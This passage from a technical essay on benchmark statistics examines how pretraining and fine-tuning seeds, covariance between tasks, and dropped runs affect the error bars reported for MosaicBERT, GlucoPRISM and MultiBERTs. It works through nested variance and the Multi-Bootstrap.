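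These results look very different from T5's, where the implied correlations were slightly negative. One likely reason is that van der Wal and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds separate noise to each task, which weakens any correlation between task scores. They also tested every task on the same final checkpoint, whereas the T5 team picked the best checkpoint for each task. The models differ greatly too, so we can't infer the exact correlation for a fine-tuned BERT from the Pythia results.

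However, the effect of the pretraining seed can persist after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each model to work out angles between cities, then tested it on combinations of regions that were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, even though the final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band. Repeating the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 seeds each changed the results much less, except for models on the borderline between good and bad. The experiment had only one fine-tuning task, so it cannot show covariance between tasks.

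### Where MosaicBERT's covariances come from

In *MosaicBERT*, Nadeem, Sardana and colleagues (2023) redesigned BERT to make pretraining cheaper. Their base model reached a GLUE average of 79.6 after 1.13 hours on eight GPUs, for about $20. For the main comparison, they pretrained this model and a standard BERT-Base with five seeds each, then fine-tuned each resulting model on eight GLUE tasks.

Chance variation in a pretraining run therefore affects all eight of its scores. For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, fine-tuning started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on MNLI, because this gave better results on sentence-pair tasks. An MNLI run that happened to go well could raise the scores on MNLI and on all three of these tasks.

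For pretraining run i and task j, a simple model of the score is

score = μⱼ + aⱼPᵢ + bⱼMᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the task's long-run mean, Pᵢ is the chance variation from the pretraining run, Mᵢ is the chance variation from the MNLI fine-tuning run, and eᵢⱼ is the task's own fine-tuning noise. P and M each have mean 0 and variance 1, so aⱼ and bⱼ measure their effects on task j in points. For CoLA, SST-2, QNLI and QQP, bⱼ is zero. All the random terms are independent.

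Multiplying the deviations of tasks j and k together gives terms such as PᵢMᵢ and Pᵢeᵢⱼ, which average to zero because their factors are independent. Only the squares of P and M remain, and each averages to 1:

Covariance of tasks j and k = aⱼaₖ + bⱼbₖ

The variance of task j is aⱼ² + bⱼ² plus the variance of its own noise. The covariance between two tasks need not be positive. If a pretraining run that helps with grammar tends to hurt inference, the a values for CoLA and RTE have opposite signs.

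Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that pretraining luck has an SD of 0.5 points on every task, and MNLI luck an SD of 0.4 points on the four tasks it reaches. Let the variance of the remaining noise be 0.04 on MNLI, QNLI and QQP, which have large datasets, and 1.00 on the other five. With one fine-tuning run per task, this gives:

| Task | Variance |
|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.45 |
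| QNLI, QQP | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 each |
| CoLA, SST-2 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 each |
| RTE, MRPC, STS-B | 0.25 + 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.41 each |

The eight task variances add up to 7.76, so the SD of the average would be √7.76/8 = 0.35 if the tasks had zero covariance. Pretraining gives each of the 28 pairs of tasks a covariance of 0.25, and the MNLI checkpoint adds 0.16 for six of those pairs. Twice the sum of the covariances is 15.92. The true variance of the average is therefore (7.76 + 15.92)/64 = 0.37, and its SD is 0.61, which is 1.75 times the SD with zero covariance.

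The same 0.37 splits into three parts. Pretraining luck contributes 0.25, its full original variance, because it moves every task equally and averaging cannot reduce it. MNLI luck affects half the tasks, so averaging halves its effect and cuts its variance to a quarter, or 0.04. The separate noise contributes only 0.08, even though it dominates the individual scores on the small tasks. Modest correlations between tasks can therefore add a lot of variance to the average. In this example, the correlation is just 0.20 between CoLA and SST-2 and 0.29 between RTE and MRPC.

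The real shared effect may be smaller. If random variation in pretraining shifted all task scores equally and independently of everything else, its SD could not exceed the SD of the average score, which was 0.235 for T5 on GLUE. The MosaicBERT paper shows its error bars only in plots, so readers can't do the same check from its published numbers.

### Different numbers of fine-tuning seeds

Nadeem and colleagues list these numbers of fine-tuning seeds:

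| MNLI | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 | CoLA | RTE | MRPC | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using more seeds for the small, noisy tasks is a sensible use of computing time. But it rules out averaging the tasks within each fine-tuning seed, because MNLI, QNLI and QQP have only one score each. Keeping only the first seed for every task would discard 17 of the 25 runs made from each pretrained model. Copying the single MNLI score into five rows would count one run as five. Pairing the second RTE run with the second CoLA run is arbitrary anyway, since they share little beyond the pretrained model.

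The solution is to average each pretrained model's scores over the fine-tuning seeds on each task, and then average the eight task means. This gives five scores for each design, one per pretraining seed. The SD of these five scores includes the covariances between tasks, and dividing it by √5 gives the SE, with four degrees of freedom.

With the invented variances, the extra fine-tuning seeds cut the variance from separate noise from 0.08 to 0.02, but they don't reduce either kind of shared luck. Assuming the single MNLI run supplied the checkpoint, all five RTE runs from one pretrained model start from the same one. The SD of the average falls only from 0.61 to 0.56, although the number of fine-tuning runs rises from 8 to 25. The SE over five pretraining runs is 0.25.

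Treating every fine-tuning run as independent would imply 25 repeats for RTE and 20 for CoLA. The formula for tasks with different numbers of runs would then give an SE of about 0.09, little more than a third of the correct value. To estimate how much variance each stage of training contributes, researchers need several pretraining seeds with several fine-tuning seeds under each, as in MultiBERTs, a study of 25 pretrained BERT models.

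In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, a study of models for brain recordings, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) correctly average scores before computing the SD. They average over classifier seeds within each pretraining run, then over six datasets, and then take the SD across three pretraining seeds. They report one such result as 0.347 ± 0.005, labelled as a mean and SD.

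### Standard deviation or 95% interval?

The MosaicBERT paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals over five pretraining seeds in the figure captions, but as standard deviations in the main text. In an earlier blog post about the same work, Portes, Trott and colleagues also call them standard deviations in the captions of the corresponding figures.

With five seeds, confusing SD bars with 95% intervals does little harm because their lengths are similar. A 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 1.24 SDs either side of the mean. If the bars of two models have equal lengths and just touch, Welch's test gives p = 0.013 for SD bars and p = 0.004 for 95% intervals.

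The longer training runs, which include the large models, had only two or three pretraining seeds. A 95% interval extends 2.48 SDs either side of the mean with three seeds, and 9 SDs with two. If two models with three seeds each have bars that just touch, p is 0.07 if the bars show one SD and 0.004 if they show 95% intervals. A reader who does not know which kind of bar the figure shows cannot judge whether the models differ.

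### Runs that disappear

Nadeem and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-Large, the larger standard model, gave highly variable results. They dropped runs that did not converge or had outlying final scores, but gave no numerical rule for identifying outliers. As a result, some checkpoints are missing from the plot of BERT-Large's average score.

Dropping failed runs raises a model's mean score and shrinks its SD. BERT-Large was the competitor here, so its higher mean narrows MosaicBERT-Large's lead, and any lead that remains is a cautious estimate of the gap between successful runs. But the smaller SD makes that lead look more certain than it is. Dropping the failures also hides how often BERT-Large fails, which is useful to know in practice.

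Dropping runs can also remove covariance between task scores. BERT-Large did worse on QQP with some pretraining seeds, which suggests that pretraining caused part of the problem. If a bad pretrained model causes failures on several tasks, dropping those failures removes variation shared across tasks, which an error bar on the average should include. Leaving out the two outlying Pythia runs would have the same effect.

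A failed run can also be left out of an average by accident, as seems to have happened with MultiRC in the five-seed RoBERTa experiment. Zhou and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 79.01 with an SD of 12.21, but a mean F1 of 82.46 with an SD of 0.65. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. Mean recall was 68.24 with an SD of 38.17, which is what one run with a recall of zero and four runs near 85.3 would produce. If a model never answers "yes", its precision is undefined and so, in some software, is its F1. Without that run, recall is 85.3, and combining it with the reported mean precision of 79.81 gives an F1 of 82.46, the published value. The failed run was therefore apparently included in the averages for accuracy and recall but not in those for precision and F1.

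An experiment with few seeds may contain no failed runs. On BoolQ, RoBERTa-large had an SD of 0.24 with five seeds and 7.35 with ten. Nine runs near 85.4 and one near 62, roughly the score for always answering "yes", would give the ten-seed mean and SD. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59% chance that five seeds will include no failures. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, used 100 seeds and found large differences in stability between models. On BoolQ, BART averaged 70% accuracy with an SD of 10.9 points, while T5 averaged 67% with an SD of 1.6. Removing BART's worst runs would hide its instability, which is a good reason to prefer T5.

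Discarding poor runs is legitimate when it is part of the method. Dodge and colleagues recommend starting many fine-tuning runs and stopping the least promising ones early. With enough computing time for 20 full MRPC runs, the best plan they found was to start 41 and continue only the best 11 after 30% of training. Each repeat of this method includes all 41 runs, so its error bar has to come from repeating the whole search.

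## GlucoPRISM: an SD that more than tripled when seeds were added

Even when no run fails, a few seeds can give a very poor estimate of the spread. *GlucoPRISM* (Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on diabetes prediction, reports an SD of 0.15 with three pretraining seeds and 0.53 with six for the same averaged score.

GlucoPRISM turns a day of readings from a wearable glucose sensor into 128 numbers, then drops 16 that are meant to capture the type of sensor. It builds on GlucoFM, a small Google model that handles slow glucose trends and short-term deviations separately (Metwally and Li, *GlucoFM*, 2026). The benchmark has 14 cells, each pairing a prediction task, such as diabetes risk, with one of four groups of participants. The averaged score is the mean AUROC over the cells. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative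 one, so guessing scores 50.

The pretrained model stays frozen, and a simple classifier is applied to its output for each cell. Dukre and colleagues kept the classifier and the data splits the same in every run, so only the pretraining seed varied. All 14 scores in a run therefore come from the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning adds no separate noise. The Pythia scores were produced in the same way, and they were strongly correlated across tasks.

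### Why averaging does not explain a tenfold drop

The SD is 1.56 within a single cell and 0.15 for the average of 14 cells. Dukre and colleagues attribute this roughly tenfold gap to noise that partly cancels in the average. But if the 14 scores were equally noisy and had zero covariance, averaging would divide the SD by only √14, giving 1.56/3.74 = 0.42, nearly three times the reported 0.15.

The paper does not state which seeds produced the 1.56. They are probably the same three that produced the 0.15, since the two figures appear as a pair. If so, the covariances between cells in those three runs must have a negative sum, because the formula for the variance of an average holds exactly for any set of runs.

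| | Three seeds | Six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the average | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Ratio to the zero-covariance SD | 0.36 | 1.27 |
| Implied mean correlation between cells | −0.07 | 0.05 |

For 14 equally noisy cells, the mean correlation cannot fall below −1/13, or −0.077, and the three-seed figure is close to that limit. If the true correlation were this negative, losses on some cells would offset nearly all the gains on others. That seems unlikely for cells that share a pretrained model and, within each group, many of the same participants.

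Chance is a more plausible explanation. If the cells were uncorrelated and the true SD were 0.42, three seeds would give an SD of 0.15 or less about 12% of the time. Six seeds would give an SD of 0.53 or more about 15% of the time, so the small positive correlation could also be due to chance.

The six-seed correlation may also be slightly too high. If the 1.56 is a plain average of 14 SDs from three runs each, it is probably an underestimate, because an SD from three normally distributed scores averages 89% of the true value. Correcting for this raises the zero-covariance SD to 0.47 and lowers the six-seed correlation to 0.02. Any real differences in noise between the cells would lower the correlation further.

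### A second average from the same three models

Dukre and colleagues also trained classifiers on one group of participants and tested them on another, in 12 combinations of groups and tasks. They list every SD over the three seeds for these combinations, so the zero-covariance SD does not depend on a single summary figure.

The 12 SDs range from 0.2 to 4.2, and their squares add up to 30.5. With zero covariance, the SD of the average would be √30.5/12 = 0.46. The directly measured SD is 0.54, which implies a mean correlation of 0.07. One combination, insulin resistance predicted from the smallest set of sensors to the cohort with two, accounts for 58% of the summed variance.

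 That is, the classifier learned from people who wore one type of sensor, and its test group wore two types.

The same three models give a slightly negative correlation on one average and a slightly positive one on the other, as we would expect if both correlations were mostly noise.

### What the added seeds changed

The published mean rose from 68.01 over three seeds to 68.44 over six, so the three added seeds averaged about 68.87, which is 0.86 higher than the original three. These figures do not support Dukre and colleagues' claim that the extra seeds, as expected of new draws from the same distribution, "widen the spread rather than shifting the estimate".

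This gap accounts for most of the larger SD. The squared deviations of all six scores from their mean sum to 5 × 0.53² = 1.40. The spread within the original three contributes 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, and the gap between the two groups contributes 6 × 0.43² = 1.11, or 79% of the total. The remaining 0.25 comes from the spread within the added seeds and implies an SD of about 0.35 among them.

Seed 5 scored 69.2, the best of the six, which implies that the other two added seeds scored about 68.5 and 68.9. The three original scores had a mean of 68.01 and an SD of 0.15, so each was within 0.17 of the mean. Every added seed therefore beat every original one. If all six seeds were equivalent, every score in one group of three would be higher than every score in the other in 10% of random splits, so the result is only mildly surprising.

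When all the scores come from the same normal distribution, the average SD rises by only 7% between three seeds and six. An increase by a factor of 3.5 suggests that the first estimate was unusually low.

Other results from the paper support this. When Dukre and colleagues restored two of the 16 dropped numbers, the same three models' average barely changed, at 67.97, but the SD was 0.62. With all 16 restored, it was 0.66. Most of the apparent gain in stability from dropping the sensor numbers disappeared in a separate set of trainings with the same three seed numbers, where the SD was 0.36 without the sensor numbers and 0.41 with them.

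### A confidence interval for an SD

An SD has its own margin of error, which can be calculated if the runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed. In that case (n − 1)s²/σ², where s is the measured SD and σ the true one, follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared, independent standard normal values. HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a university mathematics text, derives an interval for the variance from it and takes square roots to get one for the SD. In the form that SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure* gives, the limits of a 95% interval are

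s × √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) and s × √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the distribution. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.051. The limits are therefore s × √(2/7.38) = 0.52s and s × √(2/0.051) = 6.3s.

| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × SD | 6.3 × SD |
| 6 | 0.62 × SD | 2.45 × SD |
| 10 | 0.69 × SD | 1.83 × SD |
| 18 | 0.75 × SD | 1.50 × SD |

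The upper limit is so high for three seeds because three scores can easily fall close together by chance. NIST's *Statistical Techniques* (2019), a guide from the US measurement institute, warns that a few measurements tend to look more precise than they are, because they often miss the rare large deviations. If scores are normally distributed, an SD from three runs is below the true SD 63% of the time.

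For GlucoPRISM, the interval for the SD runs from 0.08 to 0.94 with three seeds and from 0.33 to 1.30 with six. The three-seed interval includes both 0.42 and 0.53, so the two reported SDs do not conflict. But three seeds are too few to tell whether the model's average barely varies or varies by almost a point. If occasional runs fail badly, the scores are not normally distributed and both intervals may be too narrow.

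Comparing the stability of two models is harder still. The F-test that NIST describes divides the larger variance by the smaller. With ten runs each, the ratio must exceed 4.03, so one SD must be about twice the other. With three runs each, the threshold is 39, and one SD must be more than six times the other.

GlucoFM's SD over three seeds was 1.08, 7.2 times GlucoPRISM's 0.15, and the difference is significant even by this test (p = 0.04). But the separate trainings don't support the conclusion that GlucoPRISM is much more stable. The order was reversed there, with an SD of 0.22 for GlucoFM and 0.36 for GlucoPRISM.

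### Estimating covariance from a few seeds

Correlations between individual tasks are even less reliable than SDs. If two tasks are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, a correlation measured with three seeds has a 67% chance of being stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, and a 29% chance of being stronger than 0.9. With six seeds, these chances fall to 31% and 1.5%. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.997 with three seeds, or 0.81 with six.

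Averaging over the 91 pairs formed by the 14 cells makes the estimate of the mean correlation more precise, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because all the correlations come from the same few runs. If the cells were uncorrelated and equally noisy, the implied mean correlation would have an SE of about 0.07 with three seeds and 0.05 with six. Both GlucoPRISM estimates are therefore about one SE from zero.

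With 14 equally noisy tasks, a mean correlation of only 0.05 raises the SD of the average by 28%, and one of 0.3 more than doubles it. If the per-cell SD of 1.56 is taken as exact, the chi-square intervals allow mean correlations from −0.07 to 0.32 with three seeds and from −0.03 to 0.67 with six, and a correlation of 0.67 would triple the error bar.

Authors with three seeds therefore have to choose between a directly measured SD that is very noisy and a zero-covariance SD that may be wrong. For GlucoPRISM, the zero-covariance SD of 0.42 was much closer to the six-seed SD than the directly measured 0.15 was. For the Pythia models, the zero-covariance SD would have been much too small.

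### Why the headline uses three seeds

Dukre and colleagues use the three-seed result in all their headline comparisons and show the six-seed result only for reference. Some of the competing models were ready-made. Dukre and colleagues trained the others, including GlucoFM, on seeds 0, 1 and 2, and they argue that a six-seed mean cannot be paired with a three-seed one.

Using the same seeds for every model trained for the GlucoPRISM paper is fair, and it reduces GlucoPRISM's lead over GlucoFM, which averaged 65.85, from 2.59 points to 2.16. The paper also leaves seed 5, which is released as the main model, out of the comparisons because it was selected for its benchmark score.

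The argument about pairing is weaker because it applies to a test on seed-by-seed differences. The main test is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences across the 14 cells consistently favour one model. Because it pairs cells rather than seeds, it could use means over different numbers of seeds. GlucoPRISM wins 13 of the 14 cells, with a p-value of 0.031 after correction for ten comparisons. This is evidence that the lead is spread across tasks for these trained models, but it does not measure how much the lead would change if both models were trained again.

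Welch's test on the averaged scores addresses that question. With three seeds each, it gives t = 3.4 with 2.1 degrees of freedom and p = 0.07. With all six GlucoPRISM seeds, it gives t = 3.9 with 2.5 degrees of freedom and p of about 0.04. GlucoPRISM's suspiciously small SD hardly affects the three-seed result, because 98% of the squared SE comes from GlucoFM. The separate trainings give stronger evidence that GlucoPRISM is better, with a lead of 4.9 points. But that lead is more than twice the headline one, mainly because GlucoFM's average fell to 62.99, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

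The main drawback of using three seeds is the error bar. Dukre and colleagues attach an SD of 0.15 to their headline score, although their additional runs indicate a much larger value. Seed 5 exceeded the three-seed mean by almost eight times the reported SD. They could have kept the matched comparison and still given 0.53 as the best available estimate of the spread.

Training GlucoFM on seeds 3, 4 and 5 as well would have allowed a matched comparison with six seeds. A GlucoPRISM training run takes about 36 minutes on one GPU, and GlucoFM is slightly smaller, so the three extra runs would probably have taken less than two hours.

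## MultiBERTs: separating pretraining seeds from fine-tuning seeds

GlucoPRISM's pretrained model stays frozen, so its scores vary only with the pretraining seed. A fine-tuned model's scores also vary with the fine-tuning seed, and separating the two effects requires repeating both stages of training. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained 25 models with the same code, data and settings, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of eight GLUE tasks, trying four learning rates and reporting the best.

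Each pretraining run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. All the fine-tuning for one model, including the search over learning rates, took about 208 GPU-hours. This difference in compute is why most studies have many fine-tuning runs and few pretraining seeds.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and found that a run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders.

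### How much the 25 models differ

Sellam and colleagues show the GLUE scores only as histograms, without SDs. On most tasks, the original BERT checkpoint falls within the range of the 25 new models. It beats all of them on QQP and does worse than they do on the question-answering test SQuAD. Seed luck or training length could explain these differences, because the new models trained for two million steps and the original for one million. New models stopped at one million steps matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE. With two million steps, they matched it on GLUE and did much better on SQuAD.

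The paper also reports how often two fine-tuned models give the same answer. Models that share a pretraining seed can disagree only because of fine-tuning, while those with different seeds can disagree because of either stage. For a yes-or-no answer, the chance that two runs disagree is twice the variance, so comparing the two rates gives the share of the variance that comes from pretraining. The same calculation works for MNLI if we add up the variances of its three labels.

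| Test set | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds | Share from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |
| MRPC | 8.3% | 9.6% | 14% |
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| CoLA | 8.5% | 10.3% | 17% |
| QNLI | 5.0% | 6.8% | 27% |
| SST-2 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 33% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS, misleading examples | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |

Fine-tuning therefore causes most of the variation in individual answers. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern on MNLI with ten pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning runs from each. By the same calculation, pretraining accounts for 33% of the variance in the paper's smallest BERT and 15% in its largest.

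Pretraining's share of the variance can be very different for a whole score, because changes in individual answers may cancel. On MNLI they mostly cancel, and Zhong and colleagues found that overall accuracy had an SD of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. HANS tests MNLI models on sentence pairs where common shortcuts fail. Pretraining accounts for the same share of the variance in individual answers on HANS as on MNLI, but accuracy on the misleading examples varied by nearly 20 points between pretraining seeds. One plausible reason is that a model that relies on a shortcut gets many of these questions wrong together. If so, covariance between questions has the same effect as covariance between tasks.

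### Why more fine-tuning runs cannot replace pretraining seeds

Fine-tuning runs are nested within pretraining seeds, since each run starts from one particular pretrained model. A simple model of the score of fine-tuning run j from pretrained model i is

score = μ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the long-run mean, uᵢ is the luck of the pretraining run, with variance σ²_pre, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the fine-tuning run, with variance σ²_fine. Suppose there are P pretraining seeds and F fine-tuning runs from each. The overall mean contains P independent values of u and P × F independent values of e, so:

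Variance of the mean = σ²_pre/P + σ²_fine/(P × F)

F appears only in the second term. The table below uses invented SDs of 0.5 points for pretraining and 1.0 for fine-tuning.

| Pretraining seeds | Fine-tuning runs from each | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | SE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.24 |
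| 5 | Unlimited | 0.050 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.13 |

With five pretraining seeds, the SE cannot fall below 0.22, however many fine-tuning runs each seed gets. Twenty-five pretraining seeds with one fine-tuning run each give an SE of 0.22, even though fine-tuning adds more variance than pretraining here.

Treating all the runs as independent would give a variance of (σ²_pre + σ²_fine)/(P × F), which wrongly divides the pretraining variance by F. For the 5 × 5 design, the SE would be 0.22 instead of 0.30. The correct SE is larger by a factor of √(1 + (F − 1)r), where r is the share of the variance due to pretraining. This is the inflation factor for correlated tasks, with fine-tuning runs in place of tasks. The mistake also raises the degrees of freedom from 4 to 24. Together with the smaller SE, this shrinks the 95% interval from ± 0.83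 to ± 0.46.

Sellam and colleagues found an extreme case on Winogender, a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. They fine-tuned each of the 25 pretrained models five times for this task and averaged the bias scores within each pretraining seed. These averages had an SD of 0.11. Averages of five runs drawn at random, ignoring the seed, had an SD of 0.05. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the two SDs would be about equal. Their ratio of 2.2 is close to √5, the largest value possible with five runs per seed, so almost all the variance seems to come from the pretraining seed. Even allowing for rounding, its share is roughly two thirds or more.

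As a check, they fine-tuned each of five pretrained models 25 times for the task. The bias score averaged 0.37 for seed 0 and 0.57 for seed 1, and the p-value for the difference was 0.009. The fine-tuning run is the right unit of replication for this test because the question concerns two particular pretrained models. But seed 1 stood out among the five, and a strict correction for the ten possible pairs raises the p-value to 0.09.

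Zhong and colleagues had the same problem when looking for questions that large models get wrong more often than small ones. They first treated their 50 runs of each model size as independent, and estimated that the largest BERT was worse than the smallest on at least 6% of MNLI questions. But their proof required independent runs, so they combined the five fine-tuning runs from each pretraining seed into one set of predictions, which left ten sets per size. The estimate fell to about 4%. Some of this drop may be due to the lower statistical power of ten sets compared with 50 runs, and they expected the dependence itself to matter little.

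Some recent papers test the two stages separately. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), on training data for DNA models, reports SDs in two tables. One covers three fine-tuning seeds from a single checkpoint, and the other covers three pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once. The SDs in the second table also include fine-tuning noise, so estimating the pretraining variance requires subtracting the fine-tuning variance.

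*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) fine-tunes three fixed models with two seeds and states that this does not count as additional pretraining. Its full method beats the starting model by 0.10 points on a seven-task average with one seed and by 0.31 with the other. Changing the seed raises all three models' averages by 0.37 to 0.58 points. We cannot tell from two fine-tuning seeds whether the method would still beat the starting model after a new pretraining run.

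### The Multi-Bootstrap

Test questions are a further source of uncertainty, because a different sample of questions would give a different score. Sellam and colleagues handle seeds and questions together with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the variation between them to estimate the uncertainty of a result. For one model on one task, the steps are:

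1. Arrange the results in a grid with a row for each test question and a column for each pretraining seed. With several fine-tuning runs per seed, keep all of them in that seed's column.
2. Draw as many pretraining seeds as there are in the experiment, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw as many test questions as there are in the test set, also with replacement.
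4. Calculate the score of each drawn seed on the drawn questions, averaging over its fine-tuning runs, and then average over the drawn seeds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting scores as a 95% interval.

To test whether a new method is better than another, step 4 subtracts the other method's score from the new method's. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which this difference is negative. It is one-sided because it tests only whether the new method is better.

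The procedure accounts for fine-tuning noise even though it does not draw fine-tuning runs separately. The average for each pretraining seed has variance σ²_pre + σ²_fine/F, and taking the mean of P drawn averages divides this by P, which gives the nested formula above.

Leaving the seeds out of the draw can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records, reports a gain of 0.0037 for one method over five seeds. Averaging over the seeds and drawing only households gives an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. Drawing the seeds too gives an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect.

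The bootstrap must also use the same resampled questions for every resampled seed. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), on image classifiers, describes drawing three seeds and then drawing images within each selected seed. If each seed gets its own draw of images, an unusually easy image no longer raises all three seeds' scores together. The bootstrap then treats the noise from the shared test questions as independent across seeds and understates its SD by a factor of up to √3.

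*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) had already proposed drawing the rows and columns of a grid independently, though Sellam and colleagues present the method as new. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no bootstrap is exact for such data. This method tends to overstate the variance slightly because it counts noise specific to one seed on one question more than once.

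### Paired and unpaired designs

In a paired design, both methods start from the same pretraining seeds, and each bootstrap draw uses the same seeds and questions for both. In an unpaired design, each method has its own pretraining seeds and the bootstrap draws them separately, though it can still use the same questions for both methods. Like Welch's test, the unpaired bootstrap treats the seeds' effects on the two methods' scores as independent.

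Sellam and colleagues used the paired version to test whether a second million pretraining steps improves BERT. They had saved checkpoints during five of the pretraining runs, so they could compare each of those models with its own earlier state. They fine-tuned the earlier and later versions five times each.

| | MNLI | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one million steps | 83.7 | 64.4 | 86.1 |
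| Accuracy after two million steps | 84.4 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| One-sided p-value | < 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.564 |

The gain on RTE is larger than the gain on MNLI but far less certain. RTE's development set is so small that 1.1 points is about three questions. On MNLI, the bootstrap scores of the two versions overlap heavily, but they rise and fall together, and the difference is positive in nearly every draw.

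Pairing can also help when there are very few seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares language models with and without a warm-up stage on artificial data. The baseline's average scores for three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. From these rounded figures, the 95% interval for the mean gain is ± 0.29 if paired and about ± 0.52 if unpaired. Both tests give a p-value of about 0.001, because the paired test has a smaller SE but only two degrees of freedom.

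An unpaired comparison is the natural choice when two methods do not share pretrained models. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrains a model with five seeds on each of two cleaned sets of web text and applies Welch's test. The mean scores are 0.154 and 0.142, with SDs of about 0.004, which gives t = 5.2 and p < 0.001. All five models trained on the higher-scoring set score above all five trained on the other.

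The comparison with the original BERT is harder, because only one checkpoint exists. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, the MultiBERTs models were better by 1.9 to 2.9 points (95% interval), with p < 0.001. Sellam and colleagues drew seeds for their own models and kept the original fixed. The result is therefore strong evidence that their models beat that checkpoint on average, but weaker evidence that their training procedure beats the original one, since the checkpoint could have been an unlucky run. If the interval's width came entirely from variation among the 25 seeds, single models would have an SD of about 1.3 points, and a run 2.4 points below average would be unusual but possible. The true SD is probably smaller, because test questions also contribute to the width.

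### Extending the procedure to an averaged score

The paper tests single tasks, but the Multi-Bootstrap extends easily to a GLUE average. Each draw of pretraining seeds must apply to all the tasks, so if seed 7 is drawn twice, its results on CoLA, RTE and every other task count twice. We draw test questions separately for each task because the tasks have different test sets. We then recalculate each seed's score on each task and average over tasks, then over the drawn seeds.

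The invented table of four seeds and three tasks in the first section shows why this works. Its per-seed averages are 80, 82, 82 and 84. If a draw selects seeds 2, 2, 4 and 1, the task means are 82.25, 71.5 and 92.25. The overall average is then 82, the same as the mean of the four drawn seeds' averages. Over all possible draws, the SD of the overall average is 0.71.

Drawing seeds separately for each task would break up the rows of that table, so a good score on task A from seed 4 could appear beside a poor score on task B from seed 1. The SD over all draws would fall to 0.46, which is too small by the same factor of 1.55 as the zero-covariance SD. Keeping each seed's results together makes the interval account for the covariance between tasks, without estimating 28 separate covariances for eight tasks.

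The procedure also works when tasks have different numbers of fine-tuning runs, as in MosaicBERT, because each pretraining seed contributes its mean score on each task.

### What happens with three to five seeds

The mathematical guarantee behind the Multi-Bootstrap holds only when there are many seeds and many test questions. GLUE tasks have hundreds or thousands of questions, but few experiments have many pretraining seeds.

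A bootstrap interval over a few seeds is too narrow for two reasons. First, the bootstrap divides the squared deviations from the observed mean by n instead of n − 1, which shrinks the SE by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). In the example above, it gives 0.71, while the usual formula gives 1.63/√4 = 0.82. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the factor for samples of two as √(1/2). Second, the bootstrap percentiles don't account for uncertainty in the SD, as the larger multipliers of the t distribution do.

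If seeds cause nearly all the noise and their scores are normally distributed, the two problems have roughly this effect:

| Pretraining seeds | Width relative to a t interval | True coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 25 | 93% | 93% |

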